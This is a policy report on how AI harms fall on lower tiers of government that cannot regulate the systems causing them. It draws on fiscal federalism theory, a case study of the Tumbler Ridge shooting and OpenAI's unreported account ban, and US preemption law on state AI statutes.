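# When the level of government that bears AI harms cannot regulate the systems causing them

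## How the cost of a failure and the power to prevent it end up with different governments

A federal country divides power between a national government and regional ones, and a constitution protects the division. The United States, Canada and Germany are federations. The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement under ordinary statute, with Parliament in London devolving (handing down) many of its powers to elected bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The European Union adds another layer above its member states. In all of these places, one event can fall within the duties of two governments, and the government that pays for the consequences may not be the one that could have prevented them.

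With AI, the government that pays for a failure is often not the one with the power to prevent it. A company trains a model in one place and sells access to it everywhere, mostly under national or European rules on products, trade and data, where such rules exist. When the model fails, regional and city governments run most of the hospitals, police forces and schools that deal with the consequences. After a mass shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the shooter had used a chatbot, the province pays for hospital beds and school counsellors whether or not it has any power over the chatbot.

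In this report, "upper tier" means the national government, or the European Union where it makes the rules. "Lower tier" means a US state, a Canadian province, a German Land (plural Länder), a devolved UK government or a city.

### Who writes the law, who carries it out, who pays

Different governments can be responsible for writing a law, carrying it out and paying for it. Canada mostly divides responsibility by subject. William Robson describes each tier as sovereign in its own sphere under the Constitution Act of 1867, which gave defence, banking, navigation and criminal law to the federal government, and property and civil rights, municipalities, health care and education to the provinces. But responsibility within a subject can also be split. The federal government writes the criminal law, while the provinces administer much of the justice system, according to SNG-WOFI's *Canada*, a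 profile from an international observatory of regional and local government finance.

Germany divides power more by function. The federation legislates on many subjects and the Länder carry out the federal statutes, an arrangement that the European Committee of the Regions' *Germany* traces to Articles 84 and 85 of the constitution. The Länder keep control of schools, culture and broadcasting. In Scotland, according to a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the Scottish Parliament may legislate on anything the *Scotland Act 1998* does not reserve to the UK Parliament. The statement lists education as devolved and broadcasting as reserved. The Act also reserves data protection, so the Scottish government is responsible for schools while the UK Parliament writes the privacy law for the software they use.

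In the OECD's federal countries, lower tiers of government made 50.1 percent of all public spending in 2018, by the OECD's count. Education and health were the two largest items in lower-tier spending across all OECD members. In Canada the lower-tier share was 64.1 percent in 2020, and about a third of provincial and local budgets went on health. SNG-WOFI's *Germany* puts the Länder and local share at 91.3 percent of public spending on education and 88.7 percent on security and public order, but only 6.8 percent on health, which is mostly a federal responsibility there. Which level of government bears the cost of an AI failure therefore depends on the country and the service. A faulty diagnostic tool would burden a provincial budget in Canada but mostly spare the Länder in Germany.

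A government's spending on a service is also weak evidence that it controls the service. The OECD warns that its spending figures do not measure decision-making power. In schooling, it describes lower tiers of government that pay teachers' salaries "more as paying agents with little discretion" than as decision-makers.

Lower levels of government run services and higher levels regulate markets partly because this is convenient. People use schools, clinics and police where they live, and a local authority knows more about what they need. Planes, trains, ships and goods cross borders, and a producer facing different rules at each one would struggle to sell at all. In Canada, for example, aviation, rail and shipping across provincial borders are federal, while provincial highways and driver licensing are provincial, according to the Forum of Federations, a network that studies federal government.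 The rest of the explanation is historical. Health and education were small tasks for government in 1867, but they became the provinces' largest expenses as the welfare state grew after the Second World War. Nobody designed this division for a product that is delivered over a communications network and causes injuries treated in an emergency room.

### The theory: one government for the benefit and the bill

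The economist Mancur Olson named the ideal of fiscal equivalence in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Von Hagen (2002) explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* that the area that benefits from a policy should match the territory of the government that operates and finances it. If benefits spill over the boundary, the government ignores the outsiders and sets the policy at the wrong level. If benefits reach only part of the territory, the result is what von Hagen calls an "internality", which causes a similar loss. An AI harm that falls on one province while a national agency holds the power looks much like an internality, because most of the agency's public has nothing at stake.

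Wallace Oates supplied the companion result, the decentralization theorem, in a book of 1972. Suppose two provinces each want some level of a public service, and write B₁(z) and B₂(z) for what each gains, after costs, from level z. Let z₁ and z₂ be the levels that suit each province best. Then for any common level z that a central government might impose on both,

B₁(z₁) + B₂(z₂) ≥ B₁(z) + B₂(z).

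The theorem holds because each province could always pick z for itself, so choosing separately can never leave it worse off. It assumes that central provision is no cheaper, that no effects spill across the border, and that the central government cannot or will not vary the level by place. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, defended the last assumption by arguing that a central agency rarely knows what local people want and faces political pressure to treat every region alike.

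The conditions hold fairly well for a city deciding how its own schools may use a tutoring program. They fail for the design of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models), because a training decision takes effect wherever anyone uses the model, and one competent safety test can serve fifty states for much less than the price of fifty tests. Oates's working rule is to give a task to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs, and he extended the rule to regulation. The Congressional Budget Office (1997) applied the same test to pollution standards in *Federalism and Environmental Protection*.

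*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) distinguishes three kinds of pollution problem that are useful for thinking about AI. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so the central government should set the standard. Drinking water quality is close to a purely local matter, so local governments should set theirs. Most pollution harms the place that emits it and some of its neighbours. Oates thought central intervention was natural in these cases but a uniform national standard was usually wrong. How a company builds a frontier model resembles the carbon case, and a hospital's choice of scheduling software is closer to the drinking water case. A chatbot that a company adapts for one state's schools falls somewhere in between.

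On this reasoning, the upper tier should make the rules for how companies build models, and its territory is large enough to contain all the harm. But Olson's principle is that the government that operates a policy should also pay for it, and here the upper tier would operate the safety rule while the lower tier pays from its budget for the harm that occurs without one.

### A worked example, in both directions

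In a hypothetical country of ten equal provinces, the national government could require chatbot companies to employ teams to spot users in danger and alert someone. The companies would spend 60 million dollars a year on this. The national government would spend 12 million on inspectors and lose 15 million in revenue, because it alone taxes company profits, at 25 percent. The rule would prevent failures that now cost the provinces 80 million in hospital, police and school spending, the national government 5 million in disability benefits, and the victims 15 million out of pocket.

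| Who gains or loses | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Upper-tier budget (5 − 12 − 15) | −22 |
| Companies, after tax | −45 |
| Provincial budgets | +80 |
| Victims | +15 |
| Whole country | +28 |

The rule is worth adopting for the country as a whole, but a regulator that counts only its own government's budget will reject it, even if its staff are diligent and honest. Economists have long studied the same problem in taxation. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that a national government that considers only its own revenue will tax consumption too heavily, because part of the loss falls on the states' tax revenue. The example applies this effect to safety rules.

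A province can also gain from a ban that harms the country as a whole. Suppose a province with no AI companies considers banning a medical-advice feature within its borders. The ban would save its hospitals 12 million dollars a year, but its residents would lose convenience and useful advice worth 5 million. The company, whose staff and shareholders are all elsewhere, would lose 15 million in profit. The province gains 7 million, so it bans the feature, and the country loses 8 million. If the company sells a single version nationwide and withdraws the feature everywhere, and the other nine provinces have the same gains and losses, the national loss grows to 80 million. This is the economic case for preemption, the displacement of state law by national law, and it deserves serious attention from people in the governments that bear the harms.

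Governments do behave this way, at least with rivers. Sigman (2004) studied US states that had authority to run water pollution control themselves and estimated that free riding made the water downstream of them 4 percent worse, at a cost of 17 million dollars a year. Those states were too lax and the invented province is too strict, but both err because the people across the border have no vote. But spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) gives conditions under which more spillover narrows the difference between central and local control, because residents enjoy what their neighbours provide. For example, if one large state makes a company test its model properly, the other forty-nine get the tested model too.

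### Residents vote in both tiers

One objection to the first half of the example is that people who pay provincial taxes also vote in national elections. A national government that leaves 80 million dollars of damage in provincial budgets is harming its own voters, so it is unclear why it would count only its own budget.

The objection has support in the literature. Agrawal and colleagues report models that drop the assumption of pure self-interest. In these models, the national government takes state revenues into account, while each state considers national revenue only as far as the money returns to its own residents. If these models captured everything relevant, the states would be the ones overlooking the other level's losses. A national government would also need little concern for provincial budgets to adopt the rule, since it would do so if it valued each dollar of provincial savings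 at only 28 cents. If it also counted the companies' and the victims' losses in full, it would have to value each dollar at more than 65 cents. That is much harder to reach, and companies are well placed to make a ministry aware of their losses.

Several things reduce the weight a national government gives to harms borne by a province. Voters in a national election consider dozens of issues, and few will change their vote over the reporting duties of chatbot companies. Harm may also be concentrated in one region. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate in which a randomly chosen legislator sets policy for both halves of a country. If there are no spillovers between the halves, the legislator provides nothing to the half they don't represent. The model is an extreme case, because real legislatures bargain and, as Agrawal and colleagues note, a cooperative legislature compromises.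 But it still explains why a province that suffers a rare disaster may get sympathy from the national government but no legislation.

The design of a grant from the upper tier of government determines whether that tier shares the cost of an AI failure. Ottawa's main health transfer gives every province the same amount per person (see the Canadian profile), so a province that treats more victims of an AI failure gets no extra money for them. Under a matching grant, the central government pays a share of each additional dollar spent, so part of the cost would reach the national budget. The United States financed welfare through matching grants until it replaced them with fixed sums in the 1990s.

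The objection weakens the claim but does not defeat it. The higher level of government is accountable for the harm to some extent, but less reliably so the more local and unusual the harm is.

### Five accountability gaps

An accountability gap is a harm that no one who could have prevented it has to answer for, explain, compensate or repay. It takes five forms, which one case can illustrate. Suppose a provincial hospital buys AI software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software puts a seriously ill woman at the back of the queue. The hospital, which uses the system, is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer.

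1. No duty on the company. No law in force required the developer to take the step that would have prevented the harm, such as testing the software on patients of her age.
2. No information. The province cannot obtain the test results, usage logs or internal messages that would show what went wrong and who knew.
3. No remedy for victims. The woman has no legal claim, or has one that she cannot prove or afford to bring.
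4. No repayment of public money. She may win a settlement, and the province still pays for her three weeks in intensive care.
5. No clear target for voters. Citizens cannot tell which government to hold responsible, so neither has much to fear.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A reporting law gives the province information but does nothing for the patient. A strict duty on developers does little if nobody can find out that a company broke it, so the lack of information tends to make the other gaps worse. Voters' confusion about which government is responsible is the hardest gap to close through legislation. The OECD describes education as a responsibility shared about equally between tiers of government, so a parent with a complaint about an AI tutor could reasonably blame either one. The woman's family will probably blame the hospital first, because they dealt with it directly.

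### Three meanings of "cannot regulate"

Ministers in the government that bears the cost often tell affected families that they cannot regulate AI. They may mean that the law bars them, either because the constitution's division of powers assigns the subject to the upper tier of government or because a national statute has displaced their own. A lawyer can check that claim subject by subject. A province barred from setting design rules for a model may still be free to decide what its own hospitals buy.

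When a government says it cannot regulate an AI system, it may mean that it has the legal power but lacks the staff or the reach to use it. A city can refuse to buy a system, but it may employ no one able to judge whether the system is safe, and the developer may have no office, records or assets in the city. Money, shared inspectors and help from larger states can fix much of this, but a constitutional amendment would not help because the city already has the power.

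A lower government that says it cannot regulate AI may instead prefer that the upper tier act. Sometimes the reason is sound, since a single national rule may well be better for frontier models. Sometimes the government fears losing investment to a neighbour with looser rules, which economists call a race to the bottom. The evidence for that fear is weaker than often assumed. Oates reviewed studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed environmental duties to the states, and found that none detected falling standards and that there were some signs of a race to the top. AI companies may move more easily than factories, so the same may not hold for them. Still, a minister who cites the risk of losing investment is describing a choice. One way to tell whether a government lacks the power to act or is choosing not to use it is to ask whether it has used the same statute against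 a drug company or a car maker, and what was different then.

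## Tracing a harm to those who pay and those who are blamed: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Officials in the government that pays for a harm need a record of what happened, who paid and who could have acted earlier before they can tell which accountability gap the case falls into. Tumbler Ridge is a useful case because much of the record is public and both levels of government have spent money there. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in this small town in northern British Columbia, according to the B.C. government, and then died by suicide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

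### What happened, and what remains an allegation

The events below rest on OpenAI's own admissions, on public statements by ministers or on court filings and rulings.

- June 2025: OpenAI banned the account over messages that broke its policies. The company considered notifying police and chose not to, as it acknowledged to reporters, according to CP24's *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*.
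- After the ban: the attacker opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT.
- 10 February 2026: the attack took place.
- Later in February: OpenAI took its information to the police, which Premier David Eby credited it for even as he called the earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake" (Global News carried his remarks). On 24 February the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa.
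- April: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town by letter. Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California.
- Early September: survivors filed 30 more, as The New York Times (2026) reported.
- 21 September: the province filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco.
- October: OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner, who wanted documents for an investigation. The Canadian Press described the challenge in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
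- 3 December: the judge in the California cases ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, apart from passages about weapons and explosives.

The lawsuits allege more than OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI has said that it considered calling the police and decided against it. It contacts police only when it sees a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it judged that these messages fell short of that threshold, as Osman (2026) reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*. In one of the April complaints, which Michigan Public (2026) summarised, the family of a wounded child claims that a safety team urged management to alert the authorities and that the company's leaders overruled it. The province makes a similar claim in its own suit. The plaintiffs in the September cases also allege a motive, claiming that executives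 put the company's image ahead of safety, as NPR reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

A company that applied its threshold carefully but got the answer wrong is in a different legal and moral position from one whose managers rejected their own experts' advice. No court has yet examined which happened. The B.C. government wrote in July of a "documented failure" to notify police, but by then it had hired lawyers to pursue the company, so its press releases do not settle the question.

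There are also two separate complaints about the chatbot, that OpenAI did not report what it knew and that ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time of filing, said the provincial suit would focus on the failure to notify police, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The families' lawyers argue both. A rule requiring companies to report threats would address only the first complaint, so an official tracing the harm needs to consider them separately.

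### Who paid

The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 18 June that Ottawa and the province would each provide C$100 million for construction in Tumbler Ridge, which matches the C$200 million total in news reports. The money covers both a new secondary school and renovations to the town's health centre, so the school's share is less than the full amount. The two governments did not say how much each project would get.

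| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Families and survivors | Bereavement, injury, lost earnings, care that public insurance does not cover | For the courts to assess, if their suits succeed |
| Province | Half of the construction | C$100 million |
| Province | Temporary classrooms, hospital care, counselling, the coroner's inquest, its own lawyers | Outside the C$200 million |
| Ottawa | Half of the construction | C$100 million |
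| Ottawa and province | The police investigation | Shared under a policing contract |
| Town | Extra demands on a small municipal staff and budget | Outside the C$200 million |

The temporary classrooms alone are a major expense. In May, the B.C. government (2026) said it was finishing eight large modular units, with classrooms for 25 to 30 students each, and would add five more by autumn for offices and common space. Hospital care and counselling will continue for years.

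This case is less lopsided than the previous section's examples because the federal government agreed to pay half of a specific cost, as it would under a matching grant. If everyone in Canada paid the same tax, British Columbians would still pay about 57 percent of the C$200 million. They are about 5.7 million of Canada's 41.5 million people, so each would contribute roughly C$17.50 through the province and C$2.40 through Ottawa, while a resident of any other province would contribute only the C$2.40. Ministers agreed to the split after the event, for a case that the whole country was watching. A province that faces a slower or less visible harm, such as a run of bad medical advice from a chatbot, has no similar promise to rely on.

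Another weak point in the ledger is that its largest item, replacing the school, followed from a decision. The Peace River South school board consulted families, students and teachers, then asked for a new school on a new site and the quick removal of the old one. Few people would quarrel with that choice, but OpenAI could argue that the board had other options and that the new building is worth more than the one it replaces. Reidar Mogerman, a lawyer working with the province's legal team, has already begun to answer this by calling the costs "hard" and "out-of-pocket" and distinguishing them from the damages that victims can claim.

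If the province's account is fair, OpenAI had borne few costs by September other than legal ones. Sharma said then, in a statement the B.C. government published as the new lawsuits arrived, that the company had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm to those affected. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was committed to working with governments and police and to advancing its safety work.

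### Which rules might have changed the outcome

The next step is to list the rules that could have interrupted the sequence of events and name the government responsible for each. The list should include rules unrelated to AI, because an official who looks only at AI law will miss any other failures.

| Rule | Who could make it | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies must report threats above a set threshold to police | Ottawa; perhaps also the province | Police would have heard in 2025 |
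| AI companies must keep banned users from returning | Ottawa; perhaps also the province | The second account |
| Chatbots must follow a crisis protocol when users talk of violence | Ottawa, in Bill C-34, now before Parliament | The conversations |
| Gun licensing, seizure and return | Ottawa, with police and courts applying the law | Access to weapons |
| Compulsory treatment and follow-up care | Province | Care before the attack |
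| Exchange of warnings among schools, clinics and police | Mostly the province, with federal privacy law for the federal police | Whether anyone saw the whole picture |

None of the three AI rules was in force in Canada in 2025. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, points out that no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise OpenAI's decision. This is the gap described in the previous section, where the company has no duty. The only rule that applied was OpenAI's own threshold, which OpenAI wrote, interpreted and could change.

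The AI rules differ in how much they would have required. The effect of a reporting duty depends on its threshold. If the law had copied OpenAI's test of a credible and imminent risk, the company might have made the same decision in June 2025 and complied with the law. A lower threshold would catch more real threats, but it would also send police the private messages of many people who are writing fiction, venting or unwell. The McGill centre cautions against starting with reporting because it raises constitutional and privacy concerns and draws attention away from how companies design the product. The centre would begin with risk assessments, published plans to reduce the risks, and an independent enforcer.

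The rule against returning users gets less attention, but the second account is the part of the record that OpenAI's threshold cannot explain. This person kept using ChatGPT after the company had banned them. Identity checks strict enough to prevent that would affect every user, but a company could at least look harder for people it has banned over violence.

### What British Columbia asked Ottawa for

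British Columbia wanted national rules on online harms before the shooting. Shaw reported that Sharma had praised an earlier federal bill because it would have set a national standard with some oversight. That bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session to call an election. After the attack, Eby asked for "a national threshold" at which every AI company must report, with consequences for those that do not. In March he and the town's mayor met Altman by video. Eby said afterwards that OpenAI would work with the province on recommendations for federal standards, so for a time the two were preparing to lobby Ottawa together.

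In April two ministers put the requests in letters, which the B.C. government published. Sharma asked for online harms legislation with minimum safety standards for young people, and left it to experts to choose between an age ban and limits on content. Rick Glumac, the minister of state for AI, asked for Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, including clear thresholds for reporting "serious safety concerns or credible risks".

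The province wanted Ottawa to go first so that the rules would be effective. Sharma applauded Manitoba, which was already moving ahead with its own ban on social media for young people, but said such measures "must be led by the federal government" to work. The argument is strongest for a reporting duty, which needs one threshold. A company that faced ten provincial definitions of a credible threat would probably apply the loosest or the strictest of them everywhere. Someone must also receive the reports, and the police force that would receive most of them in British Columbia is federal.

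Sharma never said that the province had no power to act, and on 28 April she warned that British Columbia would look at its own rules if Ottawa did not protect children from social media and chatbots (CFJC Today, 2026). Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, went further and said he would have made reporting to police mandatory under provincial law. The section on Canada considers whether the constitution would allow this. Politically, British Columbia preferred national rules that spring but threatened to consider its own, which is the third of the three meanings of "cannot regulate".

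Ottawa introduced Bill C-34 in June, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have protocols for crises. Sharma welcomed the bill, but it did not include everything the province had asked for, and she complained that it lacked a requirement to report violent content to police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In late September, after press reports about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, she asked for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, which a province can request but not make (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney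 says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

### The case that public institutions failed first

Some people think the governments are blaming a chatbot for their own mistakes. *Canadian Politicians Cannot Blame an AI Chatbot for a Horrific Shooting*, an article from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that opposes much consumer regulation, lists the warning signs the authorities had already seen: police visits to the home, forced hospital stays, confiscated guns and alleged arson. On this view, the authorities had these signs long before anyone at OpenAI read a message, and ministers sought new powers over technology when they should have examined their own services.

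The source has an interest in the conclusion, but the point is serious, and Eby has partly conceded it. According to CTV News, he promised answers on OpenAI's role, on mental health services and on "how the guns were handled". The coroner has called an inquest, and Eby has left open a public inquiry. OpenAI uses the same facts in asking the California court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that the dispute can move to British Columbia. It argues that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health care, firearms regulation and schools.

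Ottawa and British Columbia share responsibility for policing. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is a federal force that also serves as the provincial police under a contract in which the province pays 70 percent of the cost and Ottawa pays 30 percent. If the inquest finds that officers missed something, residents can complain to either government, and each can point to the other's role.

The earlier police contact complicates both sides' arguments. It suggests that one more report might have changed nothing, since the police already knew of the household and had acted there before. But it also suggests that a report would have reached people with reason to take it seriously, because a message about violence means more to an officer who has visited the home than to a reviewer in San Francisco who has only the text.

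The province argues in its suit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must prove more than that, by showing that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. Here the plaintiffs have to establish what OpenAI would have passed on, what the police would lawfully have done with it in the summer of 2025, and whether the effect would have lasted until the following February. Nobody has yet established any of these in public. The chat logs will help with the first but will do little to establish the other two.

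A legislator can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a report would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing the attack. A court applying the ordinary test would award nothing, because 30 percent is less than half. A government deciding whether to require reports should count 30 percent of the harm, which is C$60 million of the construction money before considering the lives lost. It should add the results of the same calculation for every other case the rule would cover, then subtract the harms of false reports, including wasted police time and damage to people wrongly reported. The outcome of the province's lawsuit therefore would not settle whether the province is right about the rule or has proposed a good threshold.

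### Whom voters blame

Besides the company, residents could blame at least three public bodies. The federal government had no AI law and runs the police, the province runs mental health care, and the local school board is responsible for the school. Research on earlier disasters and elections gives some idea of how voters assign blame when several bodies share responsibility.

Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested this after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and published the results in *Attributing Blame* (2008). They asked Americans to rank seven officials, from the president down to local officeholders, by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage. They randomly varied whether people saw each official's party, job, both, or neither beside the name. Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, while job titles led them to more principled judgments,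 closer to each official's responsibilities.

This gives some reason to think that publishing a plain account of who held which power could help people assign blame. Without one, they could easily assign it by party, since the New Democrats govern British Columbia and the Liberals govern in Ottawa. But a job title worked as a cue because people roughly know what a mayor or a governor does. People have no settled idea of which minister is responsible for a chatbot, and for most of 2025 no minister was.

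Fred Cutler studied Canadian elections in *Government Responsibility and Electoral Accountability in Federations* (2004) and concluded that divided responsibility is a serious obstacle for voters who want to reward or punish the right government. In *Credit Where It's Due?* (2011), Robert Johns used survey data from the 2007 Scottish Parliament election to test whether voters take responsibility into account. If accountability works, a voter's opinion of the health service, for example, should matter more in a Scottish election when that voter thinks the Scottish government is responsible for it. Johns found little sign of this. Telling people which government is responsible may therefore improve their survey answers without much changing how they vote.

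The most worrying finding for Tumbler Ridge is that voters reward disaster relief but not preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Malhotra, compared American election returns with federal disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money but gave it no credit for preparation, although it estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. The comparison is loose, because the study covers storms and floods, and a duty to report threats is a regulation that costs the treasury little. Still, the prime minister and the premier could announce together in June C$100 million each for a school and a health centre. If a reporting rule had stopped the attack in 2025, voters would not have known to give them credit.

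## Checking who holds the power in the United States

British Columbia's ministers wanted national rules, but they never claimed that the law stopped them from writing their own. When an American governor or legislator does make that claim, a lawyer can test it in a fairly standard order, asking first whether a federal statute displaces the state's law, then whether the law interferes too much with trade between the states, and finally whether it violates individual rights such as free speech and equal treatment. The state starts with an advantage because it may legislate on any subject unless a constitution or a federal statute prevents it, while Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists.

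### Looking for a federal statute

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over state law. Congress can specify in the statute which state laws it displaces. Lawyers call this express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. A preemption clause that forbids states to go further than the national rule is called a ceiling, and one that sets a minimum states may exceed is called a floor. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws the statute leaves untouched.

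A court may also find that Congress displaced a state law even if no statute says so. This can happen when state and federal law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts set a high bar for finding that nobody could obey both. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California refused avocados with too little oil, although federal officials accepted them as mature. The Supreme Court let California's rule stand because growers could satisfy both governments by leaving the avocados on the tree longer.

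Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to regulate it. This is called field preemption. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down a state law that punished immigrants for lacking federal registration papers, because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registration.

Congress has passed no general AI law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Because Congress has barely legislated on AI, no court could plausibly find that it has occupied the field. Narrower federal statutes still need checking. Federal laws on medical devices and cars displace some state rules on those products, including the AI inside them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) blocks state claims that treat a website as the publisher of what other people post. AI companies may invoke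 it, but it fits chatbots poorly because they generate their own replies.

Federal officials' preferences alone do not override state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities of federal officers.

### Trade between the states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents states from protecting their own businesses against out-of-state competition. For example, a court would almost certainly strike down a Colorado tax that applied only to AI systems built outside the state.

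The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in crates too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and raise almost none of it, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people in other states do business. By five votes to four, the Court also rejected the producers' claim that the law's costs outweighed its benefits.

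That second vote leaves room for another challenge. Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law fails if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* would keep the test for laws like California's, and five thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. The producers lost because fewer than five justices held both views. Amy Coney Barrett, who cast one of the deciding votes, found the burden plausible but believed judges cannot weigh animal welfare against money. An AI company with good evidence of cost could reasonably try again.

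A developer challenging a state's rule about training might also have better facts than a pork producer. A pork producer can keep separate pens for California, but a developer cannot cheaply train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rule governs the product everywhere. A rule about what a landlord in Denver must tell a rejected tenant does not affect the product in other states. A state that expects a lawsuit has a stronger defense if it regulates the sale or use of AI inside its borders.

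States without AI companies sometimes worry that any rule they pass will look discriminatory, since every company it burdens is from another state. The Supreme Court dealt with the same situation in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), after Maryland, which had no oil refiners, barred refiners from running petrol stations. The Court held that a burden on out-of-state firms does not by itself amount to discrimination.

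This helps states that bear harms, but it leaves an economic problem unsolved. In the first section's example, a province banned a medical-advice feature and left the losses to people elsewhere. That ban would pass the test for protectionism because it favoured no local firm. Only the balancing test could block it, and judges are reluctant to apply that test. If a state's AI rule harms the rest of the country more than it benefits the state, the remedy will usually have to come from Congress.

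### Speech and equal treatment

Unlike the other objections, those based on individual rights also limit Congress. If a court finds that an AI rule violates free speech, neither the state nor the federal government may adopt it.

The strength of a free-speech objection depends on what the law does. Under a line of cases beginning with *Zauderer* (1985), courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a company publish plain facts about its product, although judges disagree about how far this extends beyond advertising. Restrictions on what an AI system may produce face a harder test if its output counts as protected speech, a question courts have not settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and AI companies can argue that training a model involves similar choices.

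xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested these arguments in several states. In California it attacked a law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, xAI claims the information is a trade secret. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) recorded. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected an appeal ruling later in the year.

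xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people and sets penalties of 500,000 dollars per violation. It sued on 27 July, about three months after the state passed the law and five days before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had shown no irreparable harm, and did not rule on the free-speech question. xAI appealed the same day.

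Both rulings show that a lawsuit does not automatically suspend a state law, and that a company asking for a suspension has to file promptly and produce evidence early. Neither ruling establishes that the laws are constitutional.

Equal-protection objections come from the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when governments can treat people differently by race or sex. They matter for state laws against biased algorithms, and the Justice Department's case against Colorado relied entirely on them.

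### What an executive order can and cannot do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national policy for AI in place of fifty state ones. The order displaced no state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and binds anyone else only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

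*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a close precedent. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice about foreign prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the president's memorandum could not override the state's procedural rules. Trump's lawyers seem to have accepted this limit, since the order tells officials to prepare a bill that would preempt state laws, which would be unnecessary if the order already did so.

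What the order does is set federal officials to work on the states by other means.

| Trump's instruction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force within 30 days to sue over state AI laws | The attorney general created it; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April 2026 |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 | No public list by 29 April |
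| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | No sign by mid-June of money withheld |
| All agencies: consider making other grants depend on states' AI laws | No sign by mid-June of money withheld |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national reporting standard that preempts state laws | The 90-day clock starts only when Commerce publishes its list |
| Federal Trade Commission: explain by 11 March when its statute preempts state AI laws | A proposal on 1 July, 16 weeks late |
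| White House advisers: recommend a preemption bill to Congress | A policy framework in March 2026 |

The Justice Department memorandum that set up the task force repeats the order's grounds for suing, beginning with interstate commerce. After *Ross*, that ground is weak against most laws that regulate AI use inside a state. The order also lists preemption by existing federal regulations, of which there are few. Its broadest ground, which the department used first, is any other that the attorney general thinks valid.

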